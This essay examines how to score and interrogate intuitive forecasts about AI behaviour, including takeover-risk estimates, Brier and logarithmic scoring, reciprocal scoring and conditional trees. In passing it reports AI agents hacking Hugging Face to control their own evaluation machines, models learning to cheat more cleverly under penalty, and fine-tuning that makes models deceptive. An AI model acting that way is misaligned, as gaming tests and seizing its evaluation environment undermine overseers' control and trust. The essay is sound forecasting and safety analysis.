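# Predictions of AI behaviour that rest on intuition: how to evaluate them and when to withhold them

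## What an intuitive prediction is and what can be evaluated

An intuitive prediction is one whose author cannot or does not state the reasoning that produced it. Many predictions about how AI systems will behave are intuitive, because the systems are new and the evidence is often thin. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts often have little to offer on catastrophic risk beyond best guesses. People who decide whether to train, release or regulate a model still hear these predictions and have to judge them.

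Suppose a researcher looks over the plan for a fine-tuning run, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. She says there is a 70% chance that the run will make the model deceptive. When a colleague asks why, she can only say that it looks that way to her. Her worry is plausible, because fine-tuning on data with one narrow flaw sometimes produces broadly bad behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Forecasting* that looking at the data beforehand often does not settle whether this will happen.

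Although she has given no reasons, her colleague can still examine the claim, the forecaster and the method. The claim should specify what "deceptive" means here, what the deadline is, and who will check. To assess the forecaster, her colleague can look at her experience with similar runs and how her earlier predictions turned out. The method is the general procedure she used to reach the number, which might be to read a hundred training examples and go with her gut. Other people can use the same method, so it can have a track record even if she has none.

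Chen and colleagues in effect ran a large test of AI forecasters without looking at their reasons. They wrote over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering agreement), and scored the forecasters only on their probabilities. They trained one open model only on outcomes, with no reasoning. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, that model gave the higher probability to the right case 68% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A forecaster that gives no reasons can therefore be tested, and can beat chance. The same model scored 54% when trained to write out its reasoning first, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the training examples included poor reasoning, so this result is not evidence that giving reasons makes predictions worse.

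### Reasons that will not go into words, and reasons kept back

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed that people know more than they can tell, and he called this tacit knowledge. Almost anyone can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, usually without being able to say how. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes several forms of tacit knowledge among experimental scientists. An experimenter may do something that matters without realising that it matters. An expert and a visitor may also attend to different variables, so that the expert does not think to mention a step and the visitor does not know to ask about it. Collins distinguishes these forms from concealed knowledge, meaning tricks of the trade that the expert could describe but would rather not, or that a journal had no room for.

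Tacit knowledge and private reasons both appear in a 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagree about how far abstract theory can predict the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky claims tacit knowledge when he says that much of what he knows comes from practice in applying deep generalisations to new cases, and that trying to convey this "feels doomed". He also says that anyone with real information about which breakthrough will lead to human-level AI should tell only a few carefully selected people, which would keep their reasons private. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that three people from the evaluation group METR spent weeks at the AI company Anthropic going through private data, reached a conclusion similar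 to his own, and could not publish the results.

Nobody can hand over tacit knowledge the way a company can show private data to an auditor who promises confidentiality, but other people can watch someone use it. Collins's own case is an example. A Moscow group had claimed for some 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating, but no Western laboratory could reproduce the measurement. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. The team did not see the measurement succeed in either place but still came away convinced of the claim. Their leader explained that Checkhov would say a certain change to the apparatus would make things worse, and when they made the change, it did. They finally measured the high value themselves in June 1999, with Checkhov back in Glasgow.

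The Glasgow physicists lacked most of the reasons behind the forecast, so they judged the forecaster by small predictions that they saw come true. One case that turned out well is little evidence of how often people deserve that sort of trust.

### What does make a prediction impossible to check

The most common fault in predictions is vague wording. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015), Sherman Kent of the CIA had a probability of about 65% in mind, while a State Department official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues what they took the phrase to mean, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

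In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the full lecture. Infobae notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15%. He may have grown more worried in between, and a takeover may not be quite the same event as a catastrophic loss of control. Still, someone who heard only "high risk" could have taken it to mean 15% or 60%.

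A missing date also makes a prediction hard to evaluate. Tests that find no deception can't refute "Training like this will make models deceptive sooner or later", because the models could still become deceptive later.

Some predicted outcomes can't be observed. If the fine-tuned model starts telling users false things, nobody can observe whether it is deceiving them, in the sense of believing one thing and trying to make them believe another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, so the training may have produced only a reflex, and it takes careful analysis to show that there is a deceptive strategy behind it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting misaligned answers. For each failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned answer each,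 and sampled 20 responses to every question. They counted the failure as having emerged only if the share of misaligned answers rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless fine-tuning would shift it. Anyone with the models can check that, but it is a weaker claim than the one the researcher made, since multiple-choice answers are, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a proxy for how a model behaves in open conversation.

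Finally, an author may leave open what a prediction meant until the result is known. If the model passes every honesty test, the researcher can reply that a deceptive model would pass them too. Checkhov once did something similar. He left a crystal in Glasgow, and the team there spent three weeks on it, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and got a poor result. When they wrote to him, he answered that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in a dispute over the paranormal, such a sequence of events would almost count as disproof. Checkhov was right about sapphire, but his reply was not evidence for that, because a fraud could have sent the same reply.

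### Doubt, silence and refusing a number

A listener who asks for a probability and gets none may be looking at any of three different acts.

The person may be suspending judgement, which means having considered the claim and neither believing nor disbelieving it. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that this is an attitude towards a question. People suspend judgement about *whether* a run will go wrong, never *that* it will, and it would be incoherent to do so while knowing the answer. She also thinks that the person keeps some interest in finding out. Matt McGrath objects that someone might suspend judgement and also drop the inquiry because the evidence is hopelessly messy. Friedman replies that the interest can be inactive, as curiosity often is. Flamini (2024) argues that one thing people call suspending judgement is compatible with belief,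 because a person can believe a claim without accepting it, where accepting it roughly means using it as a premise. The stricter sense, which excludes belief, is the useful one for judging forecasts because the listener then knows what the person thinks.

Or the person may have a forecast, perhaps even a precise one, and withhold it from others.

A person may also refuse to give a number while holding a belief and acting on it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined an interviewer's request for his "p(doom)", the usual term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He said he was not particularly confident in his answer and that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the post that records this, also lists Yudkowsky's complaints, including that people with the same number may have very different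 pictures of what will happen. One commenter adds that "doom" can mean an AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of all future value, which probably have quite different probabilities.

People mix these in practice. Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that unexpected good fortune would save humanity. Yudkowsky said he did not find probabilities especially helpful there, and that if he had one he would probably not publish it. When Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, Yudkowsky gave an upper bound by answering "Less."

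Suspending judgement, withholding a prediction and refusing to give a number are different acts. Someone who suspends judgement has made no prediction, so there is nothing to score. If someone makes a prediction but withholds it, outsiders will not learn how good a forecaster they are. People who refuse to give a number have usually still said which way they lean, and how they spend their time and money is some evidence of how strongly. It would clearly be wrong to interpret Nanda's refusal as doubt that AI is dangerous.

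### What the 70% means

The researcher's 70% is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident she is, given what she knows. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that a meeting will be a waste of time. That person has not consulted a table of past meetings. The only formal requirement is that such numbers be consistent with each other, so 70% for "deceptive" commits her to 30% for "not deceptive".

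Beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Calibration is a stricter test, which requires stated probabilities to match how often the events occur. Of every ten runs to which she gives 70%, about seven should go bad. Measuring this takes many runs, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. A prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. When the court upheld it, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong, but as Tetlock and Gardner point out, the forecast had left a 25% chance of that outcome. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which covered many cases, the best method's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for leading AI models that simply read the question and gave a number.

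A base rate is how often an event occurred in a set of past cases. In those tests, the failure emerged about 22% of the time. A forecaster who answered 22% to every question would be well calibrated on that set, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell a dangerous run from a safe one. The researcher predicted 70%, which implies that she sees something in this run that most runs lack.

The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar is called the reference class. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by age and type of car. The researcher could compare her run with all the fine-tuning runs in the benchmark, some of which used harmless data, or only with runs on flawed data, where trouble should be more common. No rule determines which set is right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*,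 say that in practice analysts choose by intuition. If so, a forecast rests partly on intuition even when the forecaster shows all her arithmetic.

### Three kinds of prediction about AI behaviour

The researcher is predicting the result of a planned experiment. Somebody will run it, deception can be defined in writing beforehand, and other teams can repeat the experiment with different models and data. Thousands of similar questions already have answers.

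Predictions about conduct in deployment are about what a model will do once the public is using it, and are most naturally stated as rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often the model misbehaved. They later compared these rates with those of the released model. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst, for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. These forecasts came from a stated procedure rather than intuition, but an intuitive forecast of the same rates could be checked the same way. However, outsiders mostly cannot see OpenAI's traffic, so only the company may be able to observe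 the outcome.

Predictions of one-off catastrophes are hard to evaluate. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a person who tried to stop them being as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. This is fairly definite, and he gives a period of three years. But three years without a takeover would not refute a claim of "high risk", because risky things often fail to happen, and a takeover might leave nobody able to check the prediction. He says himself that there is no reference class and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other kinds of prediction does not carry over. If a forecaster famous for calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would act on the prediction.

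Hidden reasons therefore matter much more for some predictions than for others. A listener can soon check a prediction about a planned experiment against the result, even without knowing the reasons for it. For a predicted catastrophe, no result will come in time to help, and the forecaster's record is about other subjects, so the reasons are nearly all the listener can examine. Christiano gives many reasons over three lectures, but he relies on judgement for the last step, from the evidence to a level of risk.

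## Turning a hunch into a claim that can be scored

A forecaster can make a hunch scorable without giving reasons for it. She names the event, sets a date, writes the resolution criteria (the rule for deciding whether the event happened) and states a probability. She records all of this before anyone knows the outcome, in a place where she cannot edit it.

The researcher with the worrying fine-tuning run could do this in perhaps an hour. The event could be a rise in the share of deceptive answers on multiple-choice questions like those of Chen and colleagues, and the date could be two weeks after training ends. Her criteria would state how large a rise counts, who runs the test, and what happens if the team cancels the run, which normally voids the forecast. The probability is 70%. If she feels that multiple-choice answers miss what she had in mind, it is much better for her to say so now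 than after the model passes.

Writing criteria requires imagining cases where the wording would produce a yes or a no that nobody intended. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such cases when turning experts' vague worries into questions, and drafted several versions of each. For human extinction caused by AI, the institute counts any fall in world population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The threshold prevents the answer from being no just because a handful of people survive in a bunker, though few people would call humanity extinct with 4,000 survivors.

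This kind of precision takes a lot of work. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Sempere's own forecasting group defines a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, did a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. To apply that definition, someone has to keep track of the size of everyone's training runs. Where no single definition captures the idea, Sempere favours asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index.

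### What "high" and "takeover" could mean

In his Toronto lecture on 9 November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave his reasons, so the only problem is the wording, which has a deadline, 9 November 2029, but no probability or resolution criteria.

He declined to put a number on "high", though other remarks in Christiano and Wiblin narrow it down. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, yet he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. His figure for the world he expects is therefore below 50%, but a listener can't tell how far below. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures, puts the risk at perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions.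 That condition is different, because developers could take no extra precautions and still not move as fast as possible.

The 15% that Christiano had given two months earlier comes from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), where he also put the risk over one year at 4%. A steady 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years, so he must have thought the second and third years more dangerous, at about 6% each. After the lectures he told a podcast that the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This may not be an increase on 4%, although it sounds like a big one. Measured by ratios, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, because the midpoint is about 3.2%, but on an ordinary scale the midpoint is 5.5%, so 4% is closer to 1%.

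A plain number would have avoided this. Christiano worries that giving numbers implies he has a model when he does not, but he had dealt with that in September by adding that the figures were his subjective beliefs.

"Takeover" is better defined, but people could still disagree about whether an event counts as one. Christiano's definition covers the whole Earth, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes AI that has overpowered governments and makes the decisions "in a domain" that humans used to control. If AI systems seized one small country, that would fit BetaKit's description but probably not Christiano's.

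Someone scoring the claim might count it as true if, by 9 November 2029, AI systems that no person directs control the government or armed forces of the United States or China, and an attempt to remove them has failed for 30 days. Three named people from different countries would decide by majority. These criteria exclude a general who seizes power with obedient AI, which seems right, but they also exclude a quiet takeover that nobody tried to resist, which Christiano would surely want to include. The criteria could instead require the judges to find that an attempt *would* fail. That is closer to his meaning, but the result would again depend on opinion.

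### Nearer events that would count for or against it

An event is evidence for a takeover if it is more probable in a world heading for one than in one that is not. Several events in Christiano's argument might qualify, starting with AI progress. He thinks that AI may soon automate AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Infobae reports that he raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds within two months, based on data he has low confidence in. On the podcast, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. His takeover forecast relies on these forecasts, although they are about capability rather than behaviour.

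How much should they move it? A forecaster's probabilities have to fit together, and this can be used to find out. Take someone who puts a takeover within three years at 15%, gives acceleration a two-thirds chance, and thinks the risk without acceleration is 3% (a made-up figure). The 15% must be the weighted average of the risks with and without acceleration:

0.15 = ⅔ × (risk with acceleration) + ⅓ × 0.03

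Seeing acceleration would raise this person's forecast of the risk only from 15% to 21%, while seeing none would cut it to 3%. The increase is small because events that a forecaster already expects can't do much to confirm her view.

Capability results also have a weakness as evidence about takeover, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful and stay obedient would predict the same results. For example, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

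Behaviour separates those two views better. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the platform Hugging Face and gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano argues that this followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. A later incident in which agents did either would count for his claim. He also argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A penalty that ended the cheating, even on tests designed to catch the clever kind, would count against his claim.

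Each of these events would need its own date and criteria before anyone could use it. Sempere complains that some pessimists have no short-term views strong enough to bet on.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts.

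The logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

With the minus sign, lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
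| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. Suppose the researcher believes 70% and is thinking of reporting some other number *p*. As she sees it, she has a 0.7 chance of scoring (1 − *p*)² and a 0.3 chance of scoring *p*². Her expected Brier score is

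0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21

She can't change the 0.21, which comes from her uncertainty about the run. The squared term is zero only if she reports 0.7. Reporting 90% to sound decisive or 50% to sound modest would worsen her score by 0.04 on average. The same algebra works for any belief *q*, with *q*(1 − *q*) in place of 0.21.

The squaring matters because, if her score were just the size of the gap between *p* and the outcome, she would do best to exaggerate. She would expect 0.42 by honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Her expected logarithmic score is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), again at *p* = 0.7.

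All this assumes that the forecaster wants a good score on average. A contest that pays only the top few gives her a reason to make extreme forecasts, because they give her a better chance of finishing first, and finishing last is no worse for her than just missing a prize.

The choice of scoring rule matters a lot for rare disasters. If the disaster happens, someone who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and someone who said 0.01% gets 1.00, which is nearly the same, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Anyone who said 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success can offset.

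### How many outcomes it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose two forecasters predict a series of independent events, such as failures in fine-tuning runs on different models with different data. One gives each event a probability of 10% and the other gives each 1%.

Each run without the event slightly favours the 1% forecaster, who gave that outcome a probability of 0.99, while the other gave it 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Ratios from independent runs multiply, so it takes 25 non-events in a row to favour the 1% forecaster by more than ten to one (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). A single occurrence favours the 10% forecaster by 0.10/0.01, or ten to one, so if the event happens on the 26th run, the two are almost level again.

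The logarithmic score gives the same result, because the gap between the two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. After 25 non-events, that gap is 2.38.

The ten-to-one ratio measures the strength of the evidence, which a listener still has to combine with what she thought before. If she began by thinking the 10% forecaster three times as likely to be right, she should now favour the 1% forecaster by about 3.6 to one. The evidence could also mislead her by chance. If 10% is the correct figure, 25 non-events in a row will still happen 7% of the time. If all 25 runs used the same model and nearly the same data, they might provide little more evidence than a single run.

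The closer two forecasters' probabilities are, the more questions it takes to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose one says 70% on every question, the other says 60%, and the events happen 70% of the time. It then takes about 107 questions on average for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by ten to one. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* gives a similar rule of thumb, that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

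A research team could collect 25 fine-tuning results in a month, but a forecast about a takeover within three years gives only one result. If no takeover has happened by 9 November 2029, the evidence will favour someone who said 1% over someone who said 15% by only 0.99/0.85, or 1.16 to one. Even against someone who said 50%, the ratio would be just under two to one. So three years without a takeover would be a poor reason to declare Christiano wrong.

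Sempere describes how rare events can mislead people who choose forecasters by their results. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 36% chance that 50 years will go by without one. In that case, forecasters who said roughly 0% will have better scores throughout than those who said 2%.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some forecasts can't be scored. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score them, and if a question runs to 2100, most of today's forecasters will die before it resolves. Sempere points out that incentives fail even for good outcomes, because someone who correctly bets on unimaginable wealth gets paid when money is worth least. A warning may also prompt people to prevent the disaster. Even a probability that assumed nobody would act can't be scored once people do.

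Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts when the outcome is missing. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to work hard and report what they find, her best strategy is to work hard too and report her own estimate.

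Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other does not guarantee careful forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all do careful modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. The lazy solutions disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and if everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same number.

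In the fuller mathematical version, each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth, and more effort makes it less noisy. Her signal is then her best guess both of the true value and of what the others will report on average, so she matches the others best by reporting honestly. This no longer holds when the others share a bias. If she thinks they are too optimistic, she earns more by moving her answer towards theirs.

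Private information is the more serious difficulty for an intuitive prediction. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. She does best to ignore it unless she thinks the other group has seen it too. Their remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This remedy doesn't work for tacit knowledge, because its owner can't pass it on to her teammates and the other team may not have it. A researcher with a sound but unusual feel for fine-tuning runs would lose money by trusting it.

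Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive Brier scores, reciprocal scores or no score. The five best forecasters in each scored group would win $100 each. The reciprocal group had to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in an earlier tournament.

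On a standardised measure of error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group with no score. The difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values people thought possible, the Brier group did somewhat better (−0.61 against −0.51).

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence for using it on questions about extinction. The superforecasters were the most accurate people in the study, with a median of −0.87, so predicting their answers was nearly the same as predicting the truth. For extinction, nobody knows which panel's answers people should predict.

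A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order (correlation 0.83). Later research was consistent with parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but offered little support for the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had thought the most effective single measure.

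The death toll forecasts could be checked. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual toll was just under 379,000, which was high but within the range they had allowed for. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the toll had already reached almost 317,000 by the end of that September. Agreement between independent groups can't reveal an error that both groups share. Of 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted to sometimes reporting something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences averaged only about 15%.

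The Forecasting Research Institute then used reciprocal scores for long-range questions in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Among the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the figures fell to 0.088% and 0.24%. These lower figures don't establish that better forecasters are less worried. The superforecasters scored higher because they predicted *each other* well, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Only five experts were in that top fifth, and nobody has shown that people who predict their colleagues well are also more accurate about events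 80 years away.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that such methods would be worth having even if they helped only with planning one to five years ahead, because they could be expected to save so many lives. That seems a reasonable argument for getting people to make the effort, but it is much less help to someone who wants to know whether a particular forecaster is right about extinction.

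### Asking which warning signs would change a forecast

The institute's other approach is to look for earlier events that bear on the outcome. In a conditional tree, each branching point is an event that might happen by a certain date, and the forecaster states how her probability of the final outcome would change if it did.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and then for events with at least a 10% chance that would shift that probability a lot. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters screened these, spending about a minute on each, and the team chose 13 for closer study, including two popular questions from forecasting websites. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on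 each of the 13, while 11 experts answered random subsets. The team later added more questions for the superforecasters.

The team ranked the questions by how much a forecaster would expect to learn from each answer. They measured this as the expected improvement in the logarithmic score of her extinction forecast, as a percentage of the improvement she would expect from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change her mind.

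One superforecaster, for example, gave a 0.5% chance to a "warning shot" in which, by 2030, AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms, such as by freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. She said that this event would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For her numbers to be consistent, that probability must fall to about 0.05% if the event doesn't happen. Her expected logarithmic score falls from 0.0079 before she learns whether the event happened to 0.0059 afterwards, an improvement of 25%.

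The average for that question across all eight superforecasters was only 3.55%, and most of it came from this one person. None of the others thought the event would make extinction noticeably more likely. It was still the highest-ranked question for 2030 among both the superforecasters and the experts. On average, questions from the interviews that were due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones from forecasting websites. But the best question overall, about AI systems unintentionally killing over a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%, which means that, by the superforecasters' own estimates, even the best warning sign would leave almost all of their uncertainty about extinction in place.

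Some of these questions also suit Christiano's claim. One is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI costing more than $5 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, such as acquiring resources, manipulating people or hacking. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance and said it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 2.4 on average. The experts gave it a 54% chance and a factor of 1.4. The Hugging Face break-in involved hacking, but that alone would not settle the question, because the criteria also require an attempt to shut the system down.

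The ranking is shaky. The groups were so small that no difference between individual questions was statistically significant within either group. All the superforecasters were sceptical about extinction from AI, with an average estimate of 0.25%, and the experts were worried, with an average of 17%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the groups chose different warning signs because of their skills or their existing beliefs. Many participants also struggled to make their conditional forecasts consistent, and at first gave numbers that made the warning sign and extinction together more likely than extinction alone.

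More fundamentally, the method measures what people think would change their minds, and they may be wrong about which events come before a disaster. They may also change their minds less than they predicted. The institute could check this by surveying them again once the 2030 questions have answers. One reason for caution is that between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in a follow-up roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the group had expected a change that large from only two of the warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

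## Asking for the reasons behind the hunch

We can score a prediction only once we know the outcome, and for the most alarming predictions the outcome comes late or never. A listener can learn something sooner by asking the forecaster for her reasons. The researcher who gives her fine-tuning run a 70% chance of producing a deceptive model has already answered "why?" with "it looks that way to me", but other questions may get a more informative answer.

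### Questions that work better than "why?"

Her colleague can split the question into factors and ask for a probability for each. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the data teaches a consistent habit of lying, a 60% chance that such a habit would spread beyond the topic of the data, and a 90% chance that the test would then detect it. The product is 43%, well below her 70%. She may decide that 70% was too high, or realise that she had another route in mind, such as merely sloppy data making the model careless about the truth. To keep her 70%, she would have to think that the model would show the failure in almost half of the cases where at least one of her three steps did not happen.

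A long list of steps tends to bias this method toward low numbers, because the forecaster multiplies many fractions and easily forgets the routes that skip a step. Each factor may also be a hunch, but her colleague can check some of them, for instance by reading the data to see whether it does teach lying.

He can also ask what would change her mind. For a training run, he could ask whether she would still say 70% if someone deleted the 50 worst examples from the data. Her answer is itself a prediction, and she may be wrong, as the superforecasters may have been about their warning signs. To test it, he can delete those examples, show her the new dataset without telling her what changed, and ask for a new estimate.

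Forecasters can often judge which of two cases is worse more easily than they can explain what makes a case bad, so comparing near-identical cases can help uncover their reasons. Suppose two sets of wrong medical advice differ only in whether the assistant sounds certain or hesitant. If a forecaster gives the certain set a probability of 70% and the hesitant set 30%, a colleague learns that a confident tone matters to her, even if she would never have named it. Chen and colleagues built a similar series by mixing flattering replies into ordinary conversations, at 10%, 25% and 50% of the data. Failures became only slightly more common as the share rose. A forecaster whose probabilities climbed steeply along that series would be overestimating how much the share mattered, at least for those models.

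Psychologists study skilled workers with a family of methods called cognitive task analysis, which includes interviews about past decisions. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, the interviewer asks an expert to choose a difficult case that she handled herself and tell it from start to finish. They work out a timeline together, then go back over it, and at each decision the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what she expected to happen next and what else she considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks what a beginner would have missed and what the expert would have done if some detail had been different.

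Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical Decision Method*, used these interviews with neonatal intensive care nurses, who could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection but had trouble saying how they knew. The nurses' stories contained warning signs that were not in the medical literature of the time.

The fine-tuning researcher could talk through the last run that worried her, starting with the first training example that made her uneasy. A concrete case helps because, as Collins found with physicists, experts leave out steps they don't know are important. But if she knows the run went badly, she may remember more warning signs than she saw at the time, so notes written before the result are better evidence.

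### Ngo asks Yudkowsky for a successful prediction

Sometimes a forecaster answers "why?" with a theory so general that the listener can't tell whether it supports the forecast. This happened in the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's predictions of AI catastrophe drew heavily on expected utility theory. An agent that fits this theory chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, with each outcome's value weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky expected an AI trained until it could solve many novel problems to choose roughly this way. Such an agent tends to get round obstacles. If a regulation stops people from making money, he said, they look for a way to bypass it.

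Ngo asked for successful predictions as evidence. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme, since evolution had trained people to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo explained that he wanted predictions somebody had made using the theory that had come true.

Yudkowsky said the theory makes few advance predictions, because people have already predicted from common sense whatever it predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. Organisms might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead, so the fact that they enjoy things connected with reproduction favours evolutionary psychology, even if a sceptic objects that everybody already knew this and it doesn't count as an advance prediction. Similarly, he predicted that people will want some things more than others and will pursue them in ways they expect to work.

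Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is important evidence, but said that any theory can be made to fit them. He added that it would be very strange if a theory that makes such strong claims about things nobody can check yet gave no insight into anything people can check. Yudkowsky objected that a theory can be made to fit everything only by someone who derives predictions from it invalidly. Ngo replied that the question was whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly.

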